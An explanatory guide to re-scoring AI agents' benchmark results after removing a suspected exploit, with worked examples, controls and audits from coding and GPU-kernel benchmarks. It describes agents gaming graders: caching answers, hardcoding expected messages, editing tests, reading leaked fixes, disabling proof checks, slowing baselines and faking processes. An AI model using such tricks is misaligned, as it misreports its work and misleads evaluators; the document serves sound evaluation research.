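# De-gaming ablations: removing a suspected exploit from an AI result and measuring it again

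## What it means to remove a suspected exploit and score a result again

In a de-gaming ablation, a reviewer removes a suspected exploit from a single AI result, leaves everything else unchanged, and scores the result again. In machine learning, an ablation means removing one part of a system to find out how much that part contributed, and here the part is the suspected exploit. This check is needed because programs, rather than people, score much of the work that AI systems do in coding and similar fields. A scoring program may run tests, time code, or compare an answer with a stored one, but it checks only what its designers thought to check. A high score can therefore come from good work, a gap in the program's checks, or both.

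Suppose a software routine takes 100 milliseconds (ms) to run. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, is asked to make the routine faster and submits a version with a reported time of 10 ms. A reviewer reads the new code and finds a cache, which stores every answer the routine computes so that it can return the stored answer when it gets the same input again. The timing program gives the routine the same input repeatedly. The reviewer deletes the cache, changes nothing else and runs the timing program again. The routine now takes 50 ms.

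The *submission* is the thing under test, which here is the new version of the routine and in other cases is a patch, a trained model or the output of an agent's run. The *harness* is the code and environment that run the submission and compute its score. The *baseline score*, 100 ms, belongs to the starting point that the agent claims to have improved. The *claimed score*, 10 ms, is measured with the suspected exploit in place, and the *ablated score*, 50 ms, is measured after its removal. The *residual gain* is the improvement over the baseline that remains after the removal. Here it is 50 ms of the claimed 90 ms saving or, measured as a ratio, a twofold speedup instead of the claimed tenfold one. An *exploit vector* is a specific route by which a submission can gain score without doing the intended work, in this case the cache combined with the repeated input. Plenty of good software caches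 its results, and doing so is a problem here only because the task was to speed up the computation and the harness always uses the same input.

### What reading cannot settle

The ablation measures what the result would have scored without the exploit. The reviewer could not have known this before the second timing. If the agent had done nothing except add the cache, deleting it would have returned the time to 100 ms. If the harness had supplied a new input on every call, the cache would never have returned anything, and deleting it would have left the time at about 10 ms. The cache code could be identical in all of these cases. An exploit is *load-bearing* when the score would have been lower without it, and even an obvious exploit can have no effect on the score.

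The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates AI models, searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating and found far more attempts than successes. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, CAISI found that several models had edited the test files. OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often, with eight instances. The harness restores those files before it grades, so the edits could not have changed the score. A reviewer who read only the transcript of such a run might well throw out a score that the agent had earned. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose answer is a secret string, every model in the comparison tried at least once to guess the string, and no guess was right.

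One run can also contain an exploit that affected the score and another that didn't. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose core checker, the kernel, verifies each proof. The agent tried to edit a saved build cache and then abandoned the attempt. That edit never reached the submission, so undoing it would not change the score. The agent also submitted source code with a setting that switched off the kernel check, and it received full marks for a proof that the kernel would have rejected. If the check is switched back on, the proof should fail.

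Published audits of cheating count different things, and few measure how often a result depended on an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes attempts that the agent later reverted or that the environment blocked. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a language model helps to rate each transcript for suspicion, at about 0.3 for the first action that looks like an exploit and 0.85 or more for a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses similar thresholds and adds a top tier for runs that contain an exploit and also win the award. That tier comes closer, but it shows only that the exploit and the success occurred together. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues require "grade relevance" before calling a pass a violation, but a mechanism meets that condition if it affected the grade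 or if the agent merely meant it to. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a separate flag for cheating that led directly to a solution, which is the right distinction, though the flag still depends on a reader's opinion about cause and effect.

Assuming that a model could not have solved the problems on which it used an exploit can badly overestimate how much the exploit raised its score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports using a model to audit 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real bugs. In 63% of its successes, Opus had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out. If all of those successes had depended on the retrieved fix, cutting off access should have lowered the score from 87.1% to about 32%. When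 Jain cut off access and ran the benchmark again, the score was 73.0%, probably because the model could often have fixed the bug unaided but looked up the answer anyway. Some of the gap between 32% and 73.0% may have another source, since the two scores come from separate runs and Jain describes the network block as a best-effort control.

The value of an exploit also varies with the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in environments that contain exploits by design. Reading a planted solution file reliably raised the models' win rate. Logical bugs gave a clear advantage in some environments but a weak or inconsistent one in others, partly because the models did not always work out how to use a bug to win.

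Reading can also miss an exploit that did produce the score. A transcript records what the agent typed and what came back, but it leaves out much of what happened on the host machine, such as how the harness assembled the inputs to the scoring step. In Zheng and colleagues' corpus, a detector given only the transcript separated exposed exploits from used ones with 36% accuracy. Their system, which also had records from the infrastructure, reached 96%. Reading is still necessary because a reviewer has to suspect an exploit before removing it, and that suspicion usually starts with the code or the transcript.

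### Replays, fresh runs and controls

An ablated score comes from either a replay or a fresh run. A *replay* reruns the recorded submission, or the agent's recorded actions, under changed conditions, such as timing the invented routine with its cache deleted. In a *fresh run*, the agent attempts the task again after the reviewer has closed the exploit vector. For the routine, the reviewer would give the agent the original 100 ms version again, with a harness that never repeats an input, and time the routine it produces.

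A replay and a fresh run can give different scores without either being wrong. A replay measures how the existing submission scores without the exploit, while a fresh run measures what the agent does when the exploit is unavailable. Suppose an agent found a file of answers and copied it. A replay of its actions without the file would score zero, because the agent did no other work. In a fresh run without the file, the same agent may solve the task properly. Jain's 73.0% is a fresh-run figure, so it doesn't measure how the patches behind the 87.1% would score without the exploit.

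An ablation is an experiment and can go wrong, so it needs controls. A *positive control* is a known exploit that the reviewer plants and the ablation must detect. For example, if the reviewer adds only a cache to a copy of the 100 ms routine, the copy's time should return to 100 ms under the ablation. A *negative control* is a known legitimate solution whose score the ablation must not change, such as a routine that somebody sped up without storing anything.

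### Four kinds of trick, and a definition of cheating

Four kinds of trick matter here. *Hardcoded outputs* are expected answers written into the submission. One agent in Jain's audit obtained the hidden test files and hardcoded the exact error message the tests checked for. *Cached results* are answers that the submission computes once and then reuses where the harness was supposed to measure the work itself, as in the invented routine. *Special treatment of test inputs* means code that behaves differently, or doesn't work properly, on inputs outside the test. CAISI found that o4-mini passed SWE-bench tasks this way. *Leaked files* are any material within the agent's reach that gives the solution away, including a repository's stored history. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

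In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, gave an official definition of evaluation cheating in general. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". They divided cheating into *solution contamination*, in which the model has access to information that improperly reveals the answer, and *grader gaming*, in which it uses a flaw in the automated scoring to get a high score without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Leaked files belong under solution contamination and the other three kinds mostly under grader gaming, but one submission can involve both. The hardcoded error message came from a leaked test file, so a reviewer of that submission has both the leak and the hardcoding to consider, and will learn different things from removing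 each.

The definition depends on the evaluator's intent. CAISI's *Background* to the findings sets aside whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. That suits an ablation well, since deleting a cache and timing the code again doesn't show what the agent meant by the cache. The reviewer still has to decide what the task was supposed to measure, which no re-run can settle. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the history and context of a codebase, and in those, searching the history may be part of the task.

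Base rates of cheating vary too widely to help much in judging a single result. In CAISI's tests of models up to GPT-5, the share of runs that succeeded by cheating ranged from at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, where models looked up newer code, to at least 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. On SWE-bench Pro in 2026, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on 73% of the 49 tasks in their comparison for Anthropic's Fable 5 and on none of the 96 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the models did not all run under the same conditions.

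### Other names for the practice

"De-gaming ablation" is not an established term. The practice, or something close to it, goes by several other names, which refer to different procedures.

Jain's "strict harness" re-run is the closest match. He ran the same benchmarks with and without the leaks, so the drop in score is an estimate of how much the leaks had raised it.

Developers sometimes remove a suspected exploit before reporting any score. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from Poolside, explains that all four of its agentic benchmarks could be cheated in some way. The developers removed the leaked repository history from the affected tasks, took every reported score from the repaired versions, and then searched the runs for any remaining cheating. This is good practice, but it doesn't show how much the leak would have raised the scores, because the report has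 no scores from the unrepaired versions for comparison.

The leaderboard of GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real codebases, has a "hack-adjusted" score that penalises suspected exploits without removing them or running the code again. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, explain that GPT-5 reads each patch that has passed the tests alongside an expert's patch and votes several times on whether it is a hack. The leaderboard then penalises the patches voted to be hacks. With this adjustment, OpenAI's o3 dropped from second place to sixth. Applied to the invented routine, such a penalty would strike out the whole result, including the 50 ms of improvement that did not come from the cache.

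### A precedent from program repair

Software researchers faced the same problem before language models could write code. GenProg, a system from around 2010, repaired bugs by generating many candidate patches and keeping any that made the program pass its tests. A 2012 paper reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rescored its 414 published patches.

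Qi and colleagues found that many of the test scripts never checked the program's output. A script would accept a patch if the program merely exited without reporting an error. When they compared the outputs with the correct ones, 110 of the 414 patches still passed, covering 18 defects. They then examined these patches one by one and wrote new tests to expose the faulty ones. Correct patches remained for 2 defects. Of the 110 patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. They removed the broken feature that the test exercised, and no other test depended on it. Some patched programs could no longer do their ordinary work, such as decompressing a non-empty file.

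Besides this replay, Qi and colleagues restarted GenProg with repaired scripts and stronger tests on every defect for which it had produced an incorrect patch. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After the researchers added two more tests to catch these, it found no patches. They could not say for certain why. Correct patches may have been outside the set of changes GenProg could make, or its search may have been too weak to find them.

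They also built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. This reversed the usual ablation by keeping only the suspected exploit. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3, compared with GenProg's 2. Producing patches that deleted functionality didn't require GenProg to have any concept of cheating, because it kept whatever passed the tests and deletions were often the easiest patches to find.

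Researchers in program repair still report "plausible" patches, which pass the tests, separately from correct ones. The evaluation of *CodeMechanic* (2026), a recent repair system, lists 51 plausible patches. Manual inspection confirmed 34 of them as working fixes, and 17 of those 34 were equivalent to the developers' own fixes.

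## Planning the test: what to remove, what to leave, and which controls to run

Qi and colleagues tested GenProg's results in three ways and learned something different from each. A reviewer of a single AI result should choose among similar experiments before measuring anything, because it is too easy to justify a test after seeing the ablated score. The seven steps below therefore put most of the decisions before the measurement.

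The invented routine's timing program makes one untimed warm-up call and then times a series of further calls, all with the same input. If the cache works as it appears to, the warm-up call fills it, and the 10 ms is only the time the submission takes to recognise the input and return the stored answer.

### 1. Write down what the task permits

Some exploits are obvious on any task, such as editing the grader or inventing a file of results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) separates these from task-specific exploits, which a reviewer can recognise only by knowing what legitimate progress on the task looks like. In one of its examples, the task is to adapt a retrieval model, which searches for relevant material. An agent could submit the original model unchanged as its adapted version and still score well, because the original already beat published results. A reviewer who didn't know that the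 task was to adapt the model would see nothing wrong in the code.

The rule should cover permitted methods as well as forbidden ones. In *OWE-Bench*, agents may use published methods and read a stored copy of the web, but they may not download packages, code, data or models. Under that rule, an agent has done the work if it reads about an algorithm and writes its own version, but not if it finds a way to fetch a finished one.

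Speed tasks need particular care. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software optimisation, points out that tuning a program to one fixed workload can be sound engineering, so whoever sets the task has to decide whether it measures performance on that workload or across a family of them. People often disagree about which applies, but the reviewer needs to take a position before going further.

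For the routine, the reviewer writes: "The routine will receive inputs it has not seen before. It may store partial results during a call. It may not carry an answer over from one call to the next." The reviewer takes these conditions from the task's wording or, if the wording doesn't cover them, from the person who set the task. If that person replies that the routine will mostly serve repeated requests, the cache is legitimate, the 10 ms result is valid, and there is nothing to remove.

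### 2. State the suspected mechanism and the score it predicts

The reviewer suspects that the cache accounts for the whole gain. If so, removing it should return the time to 100 ms. A colleague thinks the cache has no effect, because the timing program may start a new process for each call, which would empty the cache. In that case, the time should stay at about 10 ms.

The measured 50 ms contradicts both predictions. Had they not been written down, the reviewer could have taken the fivefold slowdown as proof of cheating, and the colleague could have taken the remaining twofold speedup over the original as proof that there was none.

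According to *PERFOPT-Bench*, if a gain is genuine, the same optimisation idea should give a similar benefit when equivalent instances replace the benchmark's contents or hidden data. If the 10 ms result is genuine, a new input of the same size and kind should also take about 10 ms.

The description of the mechanism has to be specific enough to show the reviewer what to remove. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in SWE-bench. The harness restores only the test files, so a single configuration file added by the agent can make the testing program report every test as passed. A reviewer who wrote only "the agent tampered with the tests" might restore the test files, see no change in the score and clear the submission. Writing "without the added file, the tests will fail" would identify that file as the thing to remove.

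### 3. Choose what to change

The reviewer can edit the submission, run the recorded submission with different inputs or in a different environment, or change the conditions and have the agent start again. These three approaches give different times for the invented routine because they estimate different quantities.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the new score estimates | Time for the routine |
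|---|---|---|---|
| The submission: the reviewer takes out the cache | Harness and inputs | What this submission is worth without the trick | 50 ms |
| The inputs at replay: every call gets a new one | The submission, including its cache | How far this submission's score depends on repeated inputs | 60 ms |
| The conditions of a fresh run: the agent starts from the original routine, with a harness that never repeats an input | The agent and its instructions | What the agent can do without the trick | 40 ms in one run, 70 ms in another |

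The unedited submission takes 10 ms longer on new inputs than the edited one because it still searches its cache before each computation. Someone who ran the delivered code on varied inputs would wait 60 ms, but 50 ms is a fairer measure of the computation the agent wrote. In a fresh run, the agent may beat both times because it works on the computation instead of the cache, or it may just have a bad run.

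The right test depends on the claim. If the claim is that a submission's code is ten times faster, the reviewer should edit the submission or change its inputs. If the claim is that an agent can make code ten times faster, the reviewer should run the agent again.

Replaying a recorded exploit after a repair can show that one route is closed, but not whether an agent would find another. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent had read protected material from the repository's history. When they replayed the recorded command, it no longer worked. But the environment still contained a readable copy of the withheld test, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After they removed that copy, a new set of attempts by two models produced one honest pass and no further access to protected material.

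A replay can stand in for a fresh run only if the change could not have affected what the agent wrote. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected a set of submissions once and rescored them against each new version of a grading program. The agents had never seen the grading program or received feedback from it, so changing it could not have altered their submissions. A replay would not be enough for the routine if the agent could run the timing program while it worked, because with new inputs on every call, the agent would have noticed that the cache saved no time.

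### 4. Make the smallest edit and leave an honest fallback

If the reviewer only deletes the cache's code, the routine may call a function that no longer exists. The program then crashes and the harness gives it no score, so the reviewer doesn't learn how well it performs without the cache. The edit has to replace the cache with a real computation. The invented submission already contains one, which the cache calls whenever it has no stored answer, and the edit can send every call there.

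Some submissions contain only a table of answers and compute nothing. The fallback is then the original 100 ms routine, so the ablated score will equal the baseline score. The reviewer shouldn't replace the table with a better routine, because the agent would get credit for the reviewer's work.

An edit can also be too small. If the reviewer only makes every cache lookup return nothing, the routine still spends 10 ms searching and takes 60 ms, which makes the computation look slower than it is. A reviewer might also remove too much by switching off all storage in the program, including the partial results that the rule from the first step permits, and the time might rise to 80 ms. The right edit removes only the search and the storage of finished answers between calls.

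The removal must also change something the harness uses. In another task that Luo and colleagues repaired, a configuration field named the exact version of the repository that contained the correct fix. The harness never executed that field, so deleting it would only have looked like a repair. The agent had found the fix in the repository's history, and the repair worked only after they removed it from the agent's environment. A similar mistake with the routine would be to edit the source code while the timing program still loaded an old compiled copy.

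### 5. Run a positive control, a negative control and a sham edit

The positive control is the original routine with only the agent's cache added. The ablation should slow it from about 10 ms to 100 ms. If it still takes 10 ms, the edit isn't disabling the cache, perhaps because an old compiled copy is still in use, and an unchanged score on the real submission wouldn't show that its speed is independent of the cache.

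A planted exploit should change the score through the route that was open to the agent. Wang and colleagues, who built a system to find exploits in benchmarks, require each exploit to run through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent, using only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. If the reviewer instead changes the recorded time by hand inside the harness, the control tests a different exploit.

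A faulty test case can serve as a control for copied answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found stored results from earlier evaluations in their workspace and copied the expected answers. The test set happened to contain a faulty case that no agent could pass without copying the expected answer. The runs that had read the stored answers passed it, which revealed the copying. A reviewer could add such a case deliberately.

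The negative control should resemble the exploit as closely as an honest solution can. For the routine, a good one is a version that a programmer has brought down to 60 ms by storing partial results within each call and discarding them at the end. It should still take 60 ms after the ablation. If it takes longer, the ablation has removed something legitimate.

A *sham edit* goes through the same process as the real edit but leaves the suspected mechanism working. The reviewer might rename the variables in the cache, rebuild the routine and time it again. It should still take 10 ms. If it now takes 15 ms, rebuilding the code or moving it to another machine has changed the time, and that change accounts for some of the apparent effect of removing the cache.

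Such side effects can be large when an agent runs in the environment being changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. This was partly because strict limits killed runs when memory use briefly jumped, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% with strict limits to 0.5% with none. Generous resources also let the agent use approaches that needed more memory. A reviewer who closes an exploit and reruns the agent in a smaller container could easily mistake a drop caused by the container for an effect of closing the exploit. A sham run in the smaller container, with the exploit still available, would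 reveal the mistake.

*OWE-Bench* includes two simpler checks, which confirm that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected baseline on the specified hardware. For the routine, the reviewer should time the original again. If it takes 120 ms on the reviewer's machine, the reviewer has to time the claimed and ablated versions there too before comparing the three.

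The baseline also needs checking, because a speedup is a ratio and a submission can raise it by slowing down the baseline program. Removing a cache would not correct for this. Zhong and colleagues saw an agent slow down the baseline and obtain a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

### 6. Fix the repeats and the threshold in advance

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 740 official reference patches from three benchmarks of code speed and ran each one three times on each of four types of cloud machine. Every patch was supposed to make its program faster. The patched code was faster than the original in every run for 91 of 102 patches in GSO and 470 of 498 in SWE-fficiency, but only 48 of 140 in SWE-Perf.

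SWE-Perf's patches changed running time by a median of only 0.03%, while a typical patch's result varied by about 1.4 percentage points between replays. Its timings were no noisier than the others', but a difference that small could appear or vanish with no exploit involved, so the threshold has to account for how much the score varies by itself.

Testers can model a threshold on the benchmarks' own rules. SWE-fficiency accepts a task only if the mean time saved is more than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's times. GSO normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on each selected test. SWE-Perf uses 20 timings, discards outliers and requires a minimum gain with statistical support.

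The reviewer first times the routine's unedited submission and the original several times and finds that each varies by about 2 ms. The plan reads: "I will time each version twenty times, alternating between versions on the same machine. The cache contributed to the speedup if the mean rises above 20 ms. Some speedup remains without the cache if the mean is below 90 ms." The margins are wide compared with the variation, and a mean of 50 ms would satisfy both conditions.

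Fresh runs also need repeats, because the agent itself varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score moved by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected for each task. Considerable variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. A reviewer who hasn't fixed the number of attempts may be tempted to stop after the first failure or continue until there is a success. The number of repeats needed and the interval to put around the result depend on the size of the residual gain the reviewer needs to detect.

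Changing a threshold later makes it harder to defend, even when the reason is good. While Zhong and colleagues were repairing the grading program for a set of GPU tasks, they counted a reported speedup of at least 10 times as a successful attack. They raised this to 12 times for the final evaluation to exclude a few submissions in between that had gained speed from less precise arithmetic and were arguably legitimate. They probably chose the new figure after seeing those submissions. A few cases make little difference among more than a hundred attacks, but a change like that could decide a dispute over a single submission.

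### 7. Keep the diff and the logs

The reviewer should share the diff, a line-by-line record of what they changed, so that other people can judge whether the edit was too small or too broad. They should also share the untouched submission, the controls, the harness version, the inputs, the machine details, every individual timing, and dated copies of the rule, the prediction and the threshold.

Ordinary logs are often not enough to connect an exploit to the reward. Zheng and colleagues found that the records benchmarks normally keep could do this for almost none of the exploit attempts in their corpus. The reviewer can collect the missing evidence during the replay. For the routine, a counter could record how often the cache returned a stored answer. If the cache did so on every timed call before the edit and on none afterwards, the reviewer has confirmed the mechanism as well as the change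 in time.

Researchers can also use logs to find out why a run crashed. Six of the reference patches that Chen and colleagues replayed never produced a complete set of usable scores, for reasons including missing dependencies and an instruction that some processors didn't support. During an ablation, a crash like that could be mistaken for a failure caused by removing the exploit.

The file should also include the original score. *OWE-Bench* set eight scores to zero because an exploit had reached the graded work, and released the original scores with its audit data. Readers who disagree with a decision can restore the original score and see what difference it makes.

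### Several suspects in one submission

In Zheng and colleagues' corpus, 80 of the 314 runs with reward hacking contained more than one independent exploit episode. In such runs, the reviewer has to decide whether to remove the suspected exploits one at a time or together.

Suppose the invented submission keeps its answers in memory and also saves them to a file, which it reads whenever the memory is empty. It takes 12 ms without the memory cache, because it reads the file, and 10 ms without the file, because it uses the memory. Each exploit looks almost harmless when removed alone, but with both removed, the submission takes 50 ms. Since removing only one of several redundant exploits hides its effect, the reviewer should start by removing all the suspects together. That gives the residual gain, which is usually what people want to know. Removing them one at a time afterwards helps to show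 which ones affected the score and what to repair in the harness.

Exploits that depend on each other cause the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues note that a flaw may be harmless alone but still form part of a chain. The added configuration file in SWE-bench works only because the harness both leaves it in place and runs the tests where the file can affect them. Fixing either weakness removes the entire gain, so a reviewer who tested the two fixes separately and added the drops would count the same points twice.

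Removing suspected exploits one at a time is also better when some break the rule more clearly than others. For example, a submission might cache answers between calls, which the rule forbids, and also be tuned to one input size, which the rule may permit. The reviewer can remove the cache and report the score, then remove the tuning as well and report the new score. Readers can then use the score that fits their view of the task.

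Before a fresh run, the reviewer should block every known exploit at once, because an agent that finds one blocked may try another. In one task that Zhong and colleagues examined, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed without doing so by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Checking that the reporting program is genuine would stop only the fake script.

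### What the hacker-fixer loop shows about controls

An attempt to repair benchmarks automatically shows most clearly how an untested edit can harm honest work. Zhong and colleagues first audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They told three leading models to pass each task without solving it and gave them no access to the grading program, or verifier. A language model then read the runs that had passed and discarded the honest solutions. The models had found an exploit in 323 tasks, or 16%. They had been told to cheat, so this figure measures the share of tasks they could exploit and is weak evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

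To repair such tasks, the researchers built a loop of three agents. A *hacker* gets up to three attempts to pass without solving the task. If it succeeds, a *fixer* edits the tests or the environment to block what it did. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes. Otherwise it discards the edit and sends the fixer a record of the failure. The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or after a fixed number of rounds, usually ten. For each edit, the hacker's exploit is the positive control and the solver's work is the negative control.

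On KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop appeared to succeed completely. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro make 133 attempts to carry out exploits that others had published. Of these attempts, 62% succeeded against the original verifier and none against the final one. All of them were on one task, multiplying two square matrices, although the other tasks in the set share its verifier.

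On KernelBench, the final verifier rejected every honest solution in the evaluation, from both Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7. To save effort, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver instead of a model. That reference never called the standard function for loading custom graphics code, which most real solutions need. Some of the fixer's edits blocked this function along with the exploits, and the loop accepted them because the reference still passed. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and told it to relax the verifier as little as possible. After this repair, the honest pass rate recovered to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and still no attacks succeeded.

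The attack rate alone can be misleading. An intermediate version of the verifier owed much of its apparent protection to rejecting nearly everything. After the fifth round, it let through 5% of Gemini's attempts at published exploits and none of the attacks Gemini devised itself, but it also rejected every honest solution. When the researchers relaxed it in the same way, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed, but so did 41% of the published exploits and 61% of Gemini's own attacks.

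One honest solution is a weak negative control, and several in the same style may be little better. The verifier at the eleventh round, before the researchers relaxed it, accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's. It ran each timed call in a new thread, which broke programs that managed their own connection to the GPU's math library. Opus tended to write such programs and Gemini did not. A reviewer should therefore choose negative controls that resemble the submission under test, including some written by the same model if possible.

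On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a model did act as the solver, and the verifiers stayed usable, but the benefit was smaller. After the repairs, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for published exploits and from 39% to 17% for Gemini's own attacks. The rate of honest passes also fell, from 76% to 65%, because the loop accepted an edit if the solver succeeded just once, even if the edit ruled out other good solutions. In one task on debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected honest solutions that had reasonably changed the quantity the model was minimising.

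The loop can block only the exploits its hacker finds, and new defences can introduce new weaknesses. In one variant, the hacker could not read the verifier's code, and the published exploits worked more often after the repairs than before. The method cannot repair some tasks, such as one that required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it so that nobody could recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so changing the verifier alone cannot distinguish the two.

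## Cached results and timing tricks in speed claims

A harness that scores speed checks whether a submission's answer is right and measures how long the submission takes to return it. Neither result shows that the submission computed the answer while the clock was running. A submission can therefore pass every correctness test and still get its fast time by storing the answer beforehand, postponing the work until the clock has stopped, or tampering with the clock.

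Most documented cases concern GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. KernelBench, which Zhong and colleagues tried to repair, is one of several benchmarks that score kernels written by AI agents.

### A stored eigendecomposition

GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, held a competition in 2026 to speed up *eigendecomposition*. For a symmetric matrix A, this means finding the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector, and the factor for each direction. The directions form the columns of a matrix Q, and the factors form a list L. Each entry had to decompose thirteen sets of matrices on an NVIDIA B200 processor, ranging from twenty 32-by-32 matrices to eight 2,048-by-2,048 matrices. The score was the geometric mean of the thirteen times, which is the thirteenth root of their product.

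An eigensolver entry led a speed ranking at 1.203 ms, with second place at 7.100 ms. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, by the AI agent Twinkle, explains that the entry had stored its answers before the timer started. Twinkle had built the entry for a programmer named Matt. Twinkle's best version that kept no answers between calls took 29.932 ms. The cached entry was gone from the ranking by the time the post appeared, and Matt's remaining entry stood 27th on 13 July 2026.

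| Version | Time | Multiple of the cached time |
|---|---|---|
| Cached entry | 1.203 ms | 1 |
| Second place | 7.100 ms | 5.9 |
| Best stateless version | 29.932 ms | 24.9 |
| Remaining public entry | 39.976 ms | 33.2 |

The stored answers made the entry look about 25 times faster than the best honest version, which was stateless and 4.2 times slower than second place. The post puts the entry's lead over second place at about sevenfold, but the ratio of the two times is 5.9.

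This is one self-reported case, written up by the author's AI agent, so the 29.932 ms deserves less confidence than a time from an independent re-run. It is consistent with the times Twinkle lists for all thirteen sets from a representative honest run, which have a geometric mean of about 29.8 ms.

The 29.932 ms is the time of the fastest of many stateless versions, so it isn't quite an ablated score either. An ablated score would come from running the cached entry with the lookup disabled, and the time would be longer if that entry contained a slower solver. Twinkle also gives no overall time for an unimproved solver, so there is no baseline for calculating a residual gain.

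### Why every correctness check passed

For each set, the harness generated the matrices once. Before starting the timer, it gave the submission a copy of them and checked the answers. It then called the submission repeatedly in the same process with the same matrices, timing each repetition and checking the answers again.

On every call, the submission made a fingerprint from the input's shape and 256 evenly spaced entries, then looked it up in a table in memory. If there was no match, it ran a real eigensolver and stored the result. The untimed call filled the table, so every timed call found a match and returned the stored answer. Making the fingerprint and looking it up took most of the remaining 1.2 ms.

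The checker tested three equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The first, AQ = QΛ, where Λ is a matrix with the factors L along its diagonal, confirms that A only stretches or shrinks each column of Q. The second, A = QΛQᵀ, confirms that Q and L rebuild the original matrix. The third, QᵀQ = I, confirms that the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one. The checker also checked the output's shape and number format, and whether the values were finite and in ascending order.

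The stored answers met all of these conditions because they were correct decompositions of the same matrices. Tighter tolerances or additional equations would have made no difference. Checks like these compare an output with an input, so their result doesn't depend on when the submission computed the output.

The harness cleared the L2 cache, a small fast memory on the graphics processor, before each timed repetition, but the submission kept its answers in ordinary program variables and in the graphics processor's main memory. Its code limited this storage to about 900 MiB, and the eigenvectors for a set of 640 matrices of 512 by 512 took up about 640 MiB.

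### Taking the stored answers away

If the source code is readable, the reviewer can make the same small edit as for the invented routine and send every call to the real solver, which the cached entry already contains. The edit should keep the working memory that the honest version also reuses between calls, since that caching is legitimate.

Sometimes a reviewer can't read the code. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 235 GPU kernel problems from NVIDIA, on which some submissions contained precompiled machine code disguised as text. The reviewer has to replay such a submission under different conditions instead.

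Running each measurement in a new process clears the program's variables, including any table of saved answers. The reviewer still needs an untimed first call because many GPU programs compile during that call. One of Twinkle's discarded kernels took more than two minutes to compile. The untimed call needs a different matrix of the same size as the timed one. Otherwise, the program saves the answer during the untimed call and reuses it in the timed call, which still takes 1.2 ms. Answers saved to a file or to shared memory can survive a restart, so the reviewer has to clear those as well.

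Running each submission in its own process is a weaker safeguard. Lin and colleagues do this to stop one submission from affecting the next. Within that process, their harness makes 10 warm-up calls and 50 timed calls per trial, so later calls can reuse an answer stored during an earlier one.

**Unseen inputs for every timed call.** Keeping the test matrix secret doesn't prevent caching if the harness reuses the matrix. Suppose a harness times fifty calls on one secret matrix, and computing the solution takes 30 ms. A program that caches its result takes 30 ms on the first call and 1.2 ms on each of the other 49, for an average of about 1.8 ms. Twinkle therefore proposes that no timed input should have appeared in any earlier call, timed or untimed.

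The new inputs must be the same kind as the old ones. In Twinkle's honest run, 640 ordinary 512-by-512 matrices took 107 ms. Another 640 of the same size took only 8.4 ms because nearly all their factors were close to 1 or −1, which allowed a much shorter method. A reviewer who replaced the second kind with the first would see the solver run nearly thirteen times slower, even though it had cached no results.

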